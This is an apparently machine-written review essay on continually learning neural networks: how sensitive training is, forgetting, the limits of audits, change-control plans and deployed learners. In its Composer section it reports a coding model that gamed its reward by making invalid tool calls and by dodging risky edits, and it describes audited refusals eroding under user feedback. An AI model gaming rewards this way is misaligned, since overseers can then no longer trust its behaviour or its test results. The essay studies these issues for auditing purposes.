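| Summers and Dinneen, image classifier | One weight, smallest possible change | Start | 10.6% of final answers differ |
| Kwok and colleagues, image classifier | One weight | Start | Runs end in separate low-loss regions |
| Liu and colleagues, 77 million weights | $10^{-5}$ | Step 2,000 of 5,000 | About 27% of top tokens differ after 1,000 steps |
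| Liu and colleagues, 77 million weights | $10^{-5}$ | Step 4,000 of 5,000 | 1–1.5% differ after 1,000 steps |
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5 billion weights | $10^{-5}$ or less | Several points | About 2.3% differ after 1,000 steps |

The larger model, OLMo-1B, was far less sensitive than the small model at its most sensitive step, so the figure from step 2,000 shouldn't be taken as typical of language models. Liu and colleagues also designed a score to predict which saved steps would be sensitive, but the learning rate predicted the eventual separation better (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.64). Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which may largely explain why late training looks stable. It can't be the only reason, because Kwok and colleagues' networks became more stable while their learning rate was still rising. But a model that must keep learning at a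 useful speed may never gain the stability that a falling learning rate brings.

Damping the updates at the sensitive steps cut the disagreement in the small model from 35.7% to 0.83%. The model also learned less, and its validation loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03.

### Divergence in weights and in behaviour

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, all of which give the same function.

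Copies with swapped units also keep giving identical answers as they learn, apart from rounding, as long as the optimiser's averages are swapped too. The swap therefore meets Spivak's criterion for a map between learners. Other changes that preserve the function don't meet it, such as the change that distinguishes the two-weight memories described in the discussion of test-time training.

Kwok and colleagues checked whether the networks from their diverging runs differed only in the order of their units. They reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers remained. They might have missed a better ordering, but the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, so the networks had probably learned different functions. In fine-tuned language models, the distance between weights was little or no help in predicting the height of the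 barrier.

Small differences in weights can matter a great deal, especially in recurrent models. One example is a unit that feeds back on itself without input, $h' = \tanh(wh)$. With $w=0.99$, the activation decays to zero from any start. With $w=1.01$, it settles near 0.17 or −0.17, keeping the sign of its starting value. From the same activation, the two units' next values always differ by less than 0.01, so a test of one-step predictions could easily miss a change that a long run would reveal.

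In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) note, citing Hemmer and colleagues, that a recurrent model applies its weights repeatedly, so a small update can change the character of its long-run behaviour. They therefore judge a model by letting it run freely from one initial observation and checking whether it still reproduces the system it learned.

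Text generation compounds small changes in a similar way. Liu and colleagues explain that when two words are almost equally likely, a switch in the model's top choice barely changes the average loss, but every later word then depends on the different word. At the sensitive step, fewer than 1% of the small model's generated texts were still identical 200 steps after the disturbance. An analyst therefore has to choose a measure that fits how the model will be used. Average accuracy may be enough for sorting photographs, but someone who relies on particular answers needs to know how many of them changed.

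### How learning changes later learning

In the linear example, learning B after A lowered the prediction for A from 0.5 to 0.25, further from its target of 1. This is called *forgetting*. The step on B changed the prediction for A by minus the product of the learning rate, B's error and the dot product of the two inputs, which is $-0.5\times0.5\times1=-0.25$. Perpendicular inputs would have prevented this, as with the delta rule's keys.

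Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, extend this calculation to language models. Let $u$ be a token that the model learns from and $o$ a token whose probability we want to preserve, each in its own context. One small gradient step on $u$ changes the log-probability of $o$ by about

$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\;\nabla\log\pi(o)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(u)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $u$ helps $o$. If they point in opposite directions, the model loses some of its confidence in $o$.

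Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such losses arise. In a *collision*, a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour. In *erosion*, a great many weak conflicts add up. They argue that an analyst can spot likely collisions in advance from a quantity they call token energy:

$$E = 1 - 2\,\pi(\text{target}) + \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

If the model gives the target 90% probability and spreads the rest thinly, $E$ is about 0.01. If it is undecided among thousands of tokens, $E$ is about 1. If it gives 90% to another token and 2% to the target, $E$ is about 1.77. The dangerous updates are the ones that contradict a confident prediction. Ren and colleagues report that filtering out these updates reduces collisions. Filtering doesn't stop erosion, so they address that by keeping the response format of the new training material separate.

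The formula describes one small step from one state. Every update changes the gradients, so adding up today's values of $\Delta$ won't predict what the model will have forgotten after a million steps. That prediction again requires running the learner, or at least recalculating $\Delta$ along the way.

A learner can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to it by showing that standard deep-learning methods gradually get worse at learning new tasks over a long sequence of them. The state that the learning rule acts on changes during this decline, while the rule itself stays the same.

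Two tanh units can produce almost the same output but learn at very different rates, so comparing their present behaviour would hardly distinguish them. The size of a unit's updates is proportional to $1-\tanh^2(z)$, where $z$ is its total input. The output is 0.995 at $z=3$ and 0.9999 at $z=5$, but for the same error signal and inputs, the unit at $z=5$ learns 54 times more slowly.

Ren and colleagues find a different cause in language models. The last weight matrix, the *readout*, turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, and every learning signal for the layers below passes back through it. During long training, the model's ability to learn declined as the readout transmitted less of the signal that future tasks needed. Restoring the readout helped most where transmission had deteriorated most, but it recovered only part of the lost ability, so other changes in the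 state probably contribute.

Freezing whatever an earlier task uses can prevent forgetting. Hashemi and colleagues found that such methods preserved old dynamics best but can quickly use up a network of fixed size. Their own method gives each task as few units as it can and recycles the rest. By design, it doesn't forget, because later tasks can read from the frozen units but can't influence them. Each task still takes up some units, though, so this network may also eventually have no room left to learn.

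### Is some of this opacity irreducible?

Engineers can't predict how training will go, even though they have the learning rule, the data and the code. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this *learning opacity*. They trace it to properties that networks share with complex systems in nature, and argue that part of it may be irreducible.

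Training is sensitive to the random distribution from which engineers draw the initial weights. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the parameters of that distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. Training also contains feedback, since the weights determine the gradient and the gradient changes the weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this is why researchers rarely find a usable equation for individual weights and have to generalise from experiments. Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In another study, a humanly imperceptible change to one training image reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

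A network must respond to its data to learn from them. Stein and Raidl argue that all these properties are fundamental to learning, so removing them would change how these systems learn. They conclude that it may be unrealistic to hope to remove the opacity afterwards without building interpretable learners from the outset.

The argument shows that the properties will stay, but not that the opacity must stay with them. Two equations predict how Bordelon and colleagues' network trains, even though it has the same feedback between weights and gradient. Stein and Raidl allow for such cases, since they recommend looking for the right level of coarse-graining. They also link sensitivity mainly to the method of drawing the initial weights and less to their exact values. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment is consistent with this for average accuracy, which barely changed, but not for individual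 answers.

Some things about a large learner stay the same when its history changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage in the training of small language models when they do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. This dip appeared in all nine runs that varied the random seed, the data order or the initial weights, though the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Replacing the repeated name improved the models' preference for the right answer in every run.

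*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with 3 billion weights. Three runs with different initial weights and data orders had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The benefit of training on artificial bracket sequences first was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But the effect on a test of grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have found either a loss or a gain.

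Larger models seem more likely to reach similar predictions when trained from different seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that were trained this way. The models first became more alike, then rapidly less alike, and then all but the smallest slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

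Differences in initial weights and data order can affect even a model's average quality. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language models differed only in these two respects. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly found training broadly stable across seeds, with a few outlier runs, and found that models kept traces of their seed.

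How opaque learning is therefore depends on what one wants to predict. Researchers can often use earlier runs to predict average scores and the stages of training, but they mostly can't predict individual answers. Nearly all this evidence comes from runs on the same body of data. Copies of a deployed learner would see different data, so the same regularities may not hold for them.

### A test procedure

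An analyst can measure these effects for a particular learner by starting copies from a saved joint state and replaying recorded inputs, as in the closure test.

1. Run several unchanged copies to measure the rounding drift.
2. Add tiny random changes to the weights of some copies and to the optimiser's averages in others, and run them on the same inputs. Try several sizes, and check that rounding hasn't erased the changes. Repeat this from several saved states, since sensitivity can vary greatly during a run.
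3. Run copies on the same inputs in different random orders.
4. Group the inputs by task and run several copies for each order of the tasks, shuffling the examples within each task.
5. Return to the earliest task. Test the copy before any retraining, then count how many steps it needs to regain its old score.
6. Train the copies on a task that none of them has seen, and compare their progress with that of a copy taken from the original saved state. Use the same learning rate for all of them.

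At each stage, the analyst should compare the average score and the share of individual answers that differ. For a recurrent model, the analyst should also compare behaviour over long runs without input.

The results of steps 2 and 3 need to be compared. If shuffled copies differ from one another no more than slightly disturbed copies do, the learner is sensitive, but the order of the examples has no special importance. Summers and Dinneen's classifier showed this pattern. Step 4 can reveal a systematic order effect, meaning that copies that learned task A first differ on average from copies that learned task B first by more than the variation within each group can explain. The linear predictor has a systematic order effect and no amplification. A large network may have both, and telling them apart takes more than one run per order.

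The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Sweeney gives the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level, when shuffling alone produces a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ runs per group}$$

He fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. At the lowest learning rate, the mean difference in loss was 0.00159 and $\sigma$ was 0.00111, so 8 runs per mixture would be enough to detect the difference. At the highest learning rate, the mean difference was 0.00127 and $\sigma$ was 0.00422, so 174 runs per mixture would be needed. A comparison based on one run of each mixture at that rate would have ranked the mixtures in the wrong order 43.7% of the time. The mean difference over 25 runs of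 each was barely larger than its standard error, so the true difference at that rate could be zero.

Step 5 separates forgetting that leaves a model able to relearn quickly from forgetting that does not. After learning A and then B, the linear predictor gives 0.25 for A. One more step on A raises this to 0.625, while the first step on A reached only 0.5. The predictor's score on A had fallen, but it had kept something that made relearning quicker. A model that needs as many steps to relearn A as it first took to learn it has lost more than its score shows, and if it needs even more, it may be losing plasticity as well.

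If the learner influences its own inputs, shuffling the messages in a log of conversations can put a user's reply before the answer that prompted it. The analyst should instead reorder whole conversations or let each copy of the learner interact with a simulator.

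## Deciding what to explain and what to certify

Running copies of a learner shows how far they drift apart, but an analyst still has to decide what to explain, and an auditor what to approve. The candidates are the constant learning rule, the current snapshot, and the *reachable set*, which contains every joint state the learner can reach from its starting state under the allowed inputs.

The single-weight learner from the first section shows how they differ. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.3$, its weight follows

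$$w' = 0.9w + 0.3a^2$$

Because $a^2$ never exceeds 1, a weight that starts between 0 and 3 stays in that range whatever inputs arrive. The rule alone guarantees this, but we need the snapshot to tell whether the learner has stored anything. Once the input stops, the activation fades if the weight is near 0 and persists if it is 2.97. What we learn from the snapshot may be out of date after the next update.

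Suppose the learner starts empty, with $a=0$ and $w=0$. Whether it can ever store something depends on its reachable set, which in turn depends on the inputs. If the input never exceeds 0.2 in size, a constant input of 0.2 drives the weight as high as any sequence can, and the learner settles at an activation of about 0.23 and a weight of about 0.16. It forgets when the input stops. A constant input of 0.3 raises the weight almost to 3, and the weight stays near 2.97 after the input ends. The learner can store something only if the input can exceed about 0.237.

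| Object | Typical question | Evidence needed | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | What does a given experience do to the weights? What holds for every history? | The full update procedure, including the optimiser and the choice of data | Until someone changes the rule |
| Snapshot | What does the model do now, and how? | The saved state, tests of behaviour, study of the network's internal workings | Until the next update, unless updates provably preserve the property |
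| Reachable set | What could the model become? | The rule, the starting state, limits on the inputs, and a proof | As long as the rule and the input limits hold |

One run that reaches a state is enough to show that a learner can reach it, but experiments can't show that a state is out of reach, so the last row requires a proof.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, draw a similar distinction. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, separate an agent's learning rule, which turns its history into a policy, from the policy itself and from the set of all policies the agent can represent. The set of policies it can represent is usually larger than the reachable set. For example, the small learner's equations allow a weight of 50, but no history leads there from zero.

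### The objection that the view is empty

Comparing a learner to a general-purpose computer strengthens the sceptics' objection from the first section, because the computer also follows a constant rule. Its processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves to the next one, whether it is running a spreadsheet or a virus, so the rule alone doesn't show what a particular program will do. A learner's weights are like the program, and the sceptics argue that treating them as part of the state only renames the problem.

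The reply is that a particular rule can restrict what a learner becomes. The limit of 3 on the small learner's weight is one restriction. A *conserved quantity*, which no update can change, is another. Take the memory that multiplies its input first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other:

$$w_1' = w_1 - s\,w_2, \qquad w_2' = w_2 - s\,w_1$$

Here $s$ is the product of the learning rate, the error and the input. Squaring and subtracting gives

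$$w_1'^2 - w_2'^2 = (1-s^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

If the steps are very small, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant. If that difference starts at zero, it stays at zero for steps of any size. A memory with the weights (1, 1) can therefore never turn into one with the weights (4, 0.25), whatever data it receives. This restriction rules out a real fault, because the memory with weights (4, 0.25) magnified small errors about sevenfold in the earlier example.

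A rule can also limit how much a model remembers. In the unreviewed technical report *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that an update which takes a million bits to store cannot add more than a million bits of knowledge to a model. This limit is certain but has little practical use, because they found it was five orders of magnitude too high.

The reply holds to some extent even for computers. A processor with memory protection stops ordinary programs from overwriting the operating system, and an engineer can rely on this without reading the programs.

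An analyst can ask whether a claim about a learner would still hold under a different learning rule. "This learner is a fixed system" holds under any constant rule, so it gives no information about this learner in particular. The limit of 3 can fail under a different rule, because without the decay term a strong constant input would raise the weight forever. The objection is right about claims that hold under any constant rule. It is also largely right about a big network under ordinary training, which can learn to do very different things depending on its data. The reply is right when a proof uses a specific feature of the rule to exclude an outcome that matters.

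### Understanding a network through its rule

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues for explaining the learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students who study that code understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog, even though every weight is open to inspection.

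They think understanding has so far required a compact description, because engineers can vary it and apply it to new problems. Some tasks have one, such as tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. No comparable set of rules exists for Go. Researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't read even the compressed versions.

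Lillicrap and Kording trace this to the world the network learns from. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no short formula generates such facts. They also doubt that a few summary variables can describe a brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of events since birth. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn.

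This argument helps someone who wants to build another network or improve the training, but it helps an auditor much less. If most of the information in a trained network comes from its data, two networks with the same code can differ in the ways an auditor cares about. So although Lillicrap and Kording are defending the study of learning rules, they supply some of the best evidence for the emptiness objection.

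Their pessimism about trained weights may also be too strong. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a blog post of 2 November 2026 in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights alone that the network had been trained to play the video game Pong. They also claim that Astra wrote the weights of a Go-playing network directly, without training it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that, in another experiment, Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights.

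Lillicrap and Kording had allowed that a future AI might understand networks that people can't. But the networks in these tests are thousands of times smaller than Astra, and nobody has yet read a frontier model's weights in this way. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could read these smaller networks only because its training included similar earlier experiments by people.

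### Reverse-engineering a learned rule

The case for explaining the rule assumes that people wrote it. In a *learned optimiser*, training also produces the rule, so even the rule needs explaining. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* that the tools of dynamical systems can explain such rules.

Their optimisers use one small recurrent network, which handles every weight separately and receives only that weight's gradient $G$. With $m$ for the optimiser's own state,

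$$m' = \phi(m, G), \qquad w' = w + c^{\mathsf T}m'$$

Ordinary momentum has the same form, but its state is a single number rather than the many components used here. An earlier round of training sets the parameters of $\phi$ and $c$, and they stay constant after that.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained optimisers for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
- the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley in two variables that is a standard test for optimisers;
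- a classifier with 8,577 parameters that separates two crescents of points;
- an image classifier with 82,250 parameters that recognises handwritten digits.

The researchers analysed the best learned optimiser for each of four tasks. All four beat momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which divides each gradient by its recent typical size), even though the researchers had tuned those three for each task. They compared the optimisers by average loss over the whole run, which favours fast early progress and is also what the learned optimisers had been trained to reduce.

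To find out how they worked, the researchers held the state $m$ constant and plotted the change in the weight against the gradient. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. They also searched for fixed points of $\phi$ with the gradient held at zero and computed the Jacobian there. Near a fixed point the state splits into separate components, each of which follows

$$v_j' = \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j G + \text{constant}$$

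This is momentum, and the size of each eigenvalue is the decay factor $\beta_j$. In the Rosenbrock optimiser, a single component produced nearly all of the momentum. Some learned optimisers had an eigenvalue exactly equal to the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and they performed no better than momentum.

The plots also showed gradient clipping, which engineers usually add by hand. The curves flatten out for large gradients, so no single gradient can move a weight too far.

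Two of the optimisers had learned a schedule for the learning rate. Their state doesn't start at a fixed point, so it drifts towards one even when the gradient is zero, and the effective learning rate changes as it drifts.

The researchers found the least familiar mechanism when they held the gradient at values other than zero. Each value has its own stable fixed point, and together these points form an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulls the state towards one end of the curve, where the effective learning rate is lower. RMSProp has a similar effect but achieves it differently.

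The digit optimiser also used different learning rates for different layers. It may have distinguished the layers by the size of their gradients, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that the evidence for this is only correlational. They also say they do not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together, and they leave open how well such an optimiser would work on other kinds of problem.

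The analysis was manageable because the same small network is applied to every weight, so explaining one copy explains all 82,250. But it treats the gradient as an external input, whereas in a running learner the gradient depends on the weights. For example, momentum with $\beta=0.9$ has an eigenvalue of 0.9 and is stable on its own, but when it is used to minimise the loss $kw^2/2$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the combined system becomes unstable if $\alpha k$ exceeds 3.8. An analyst who fully understands an optimiser therefore still has to check the learner's stability separately.

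### Why an audit expires

Suppose auditors test a model and find that it refuses dangerous requests. After an update, they can rely on that finding only if someone tests the new weights or proves that every possible update preserves the refusals. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a model could gradually refuse less often without any attack. Users of an imagined coding assistant object when it refuses, and most have a legitimate reason. If the model learns from their satisfaction, it learns to comply when users object. It could also gain abilities that nobody intended, for example from security researchers discussing software flaws with it.

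The post suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model drifts too far from its tested state, keeping logs of what it learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that implement safe behaviour. It says none of these is fully developed. A drift limit would have to be based on changes in behaviour instead of the distance between weights.

The post also warns that a model under continuous testing could learn from the tests. Auditors can avoid this by testing copies and then deleting them. They should leave learning on in some copies, since a network like Clark and Abbott's can be chaotic while learning is on even if every frozen copy looks settled.

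Testing the learning rule itself requires a sequence of updates. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and uses questions not seen in training to check whether the earlier facts remain usable as the sequence grows. This can expose a rule that works once but fails on weights it has already changed.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, adds two legal problems. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 decide which models some of their rules cover by the amount of computing power used in training, which becomes a poorer guide if models gain abilities later. If every customer's copy learns separately, there will also be at least as many models to audit as customers. In his example, an insurance agent unintentionally teaches a specialised model to discriminate by using it. The agent caused the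 change, but the developer is much better able to detect and prevent it.

### Approving the procedure or confining the weights

Medical regulators can already approve some changes to a device before they happen. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes its planned modifications when it first applies to market a device. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan also explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement each modification, and that it assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. When the agency issued an earlier version of the recommendations, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) noted that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices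 designed to evolve over time.

Approval of such a plan covers a procedure for producing and checking new snapshots. A hypothetical plan for software that finds tumours might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of scans. The approval lasts through many updates because every update has to pass the test, but an update can pass with a fault that the reserved scans don't reveal. The manufacturer also has to say in advance what it will change, which is harder for a general-purpose model that learns from whatever its users give it.

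The method that Liu and colleagues call in-cell learning restricts the weights instead. It applies to models released in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes together with a scale shared by a block of weights. Every number close enough to a stored value rounds to the same code, and this range of numbers is the weight's *cell*. The update may move a weight only within its cell:

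$$W = \hat W + M\odot\tanh(s\,BA^{\mathsf T})$$

$\hat W$ holds the released values, $M$ holds the distance from each value to the nearer edge of its cell (with a small safety margin), and $s$ is a constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot move a weight out of its cell, whatever the data or learning rate. For example, a weight released as 0.30 in a cell that runs from 0.26 to 0.36 can move only between 0.26 and 0.34. Rounding with the original scales gives back the released code, and deleting the update restores the released model exactly.

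The codes are therefore conserved quantities, as in the reply to the emptiness objection but on a much larger scale. In the largest test, all 24 billion constrained weights rounded back to their codes. The guarantee depends on the precision of the stored numbers. In each of two long sequences of updates, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell.

The rule also limits how much the model can learn. Each task starts from the position where the previous one left the weight. If the weight in the example ends at 0.33, it is 0.03 from the nearer edge. In models with 1.7 billion weights, each task left on average 78% to 85% of the room available before it. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a model can absorb 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as it learns from its first task, although one published release didn't follow this pattern. For the model to learn more, the operator has to round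 the weights to new codes, which produces a new file.

Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim the release's validation transfers to the updated model, and their measurements show why it wouldn't. One failed training run left every weight inside its cell but produced a model with a perplexity of about 2 million, so it could barely predict text. Over a full cycle of six tasks, the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. They also derived a formula to predict how far behaviour would drift, but its practical form underestimated the drift by a factor of up to 383.

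A developer could use a change control plan to check behaviour after each update and in-cell learning to limit the values the weights can take, since neither method does both. Using them together helps because a release that can be restored exactly gives auditors a constant baseline and gives operators a version to return to when an update fails its test.

### Learners in service in late 2026

No general-purpose language model is publicly documented as updating its long-term weights during everyday use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released one, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said much the same a month later. Hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next rewrite only their fast weights, and an ordinary evaluation already includes those changes.

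Research has moved closer to products during 2026. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a model's weights from its experience while people use it through a normal chat interface. On an adversarial task, the system forgot less than a model that kept its experience in the context. On 27 October, Google researchers publicised a method that moves recent experience into long-term weights during scheduled offline periods. As Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains, the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define, so it fits the fixed-system description. The article treats the method's use in products as a possibility.

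In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of those weights itself. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Every session starts from the original weights, so the gains don't accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve each edited model.

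The documented learners in service have narrower jobs:

| System | What it learns | Update cycle | Documented checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Which code edits to suggest | 1.5–2 hours | Share of suggestions that users accept |
| Cursor Composer | How to carry out coding tasks | As little as 5 hours | Test suites before release, A/B tests, monitoring |
| Lyft's matching system | Which driver to send to which rider | Continual, from live results | Switchback experiments before global launch |

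Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Online learning led it to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, Lyft deployed a system that updates its estimates from the outcome of each match. Its designers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". They tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in the same market, because each match changes which drivers are free for the next.

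Composer is the best documented of the three. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how Cursor updates the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and calculates a change to all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions, so users always work with a snapshot that has passed some tests. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

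The post also describes two faults that came from the learning rule. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Suppose the model fails a hard task 80% of the time, with a reward of −1 for failure and +1 for success. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Testing the snapshot could reveal these calls, but their cause was the rule for choosing data. Engineers fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as failures.

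In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Both repairs changed $F$, so an analysis of the old learning rule would no longer apply.

Frequent releases make slow deterioration easy to miss. A five-hour cycle allows about 33 checkpoints a week. If each one lowers some score by 0.1 points and the test can detect only drops of at least one point, every checkpoint will look as good as the one before it, even though the score falls by 3.3 points in a week. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier snapshot would reveal the decline after about ten releases.
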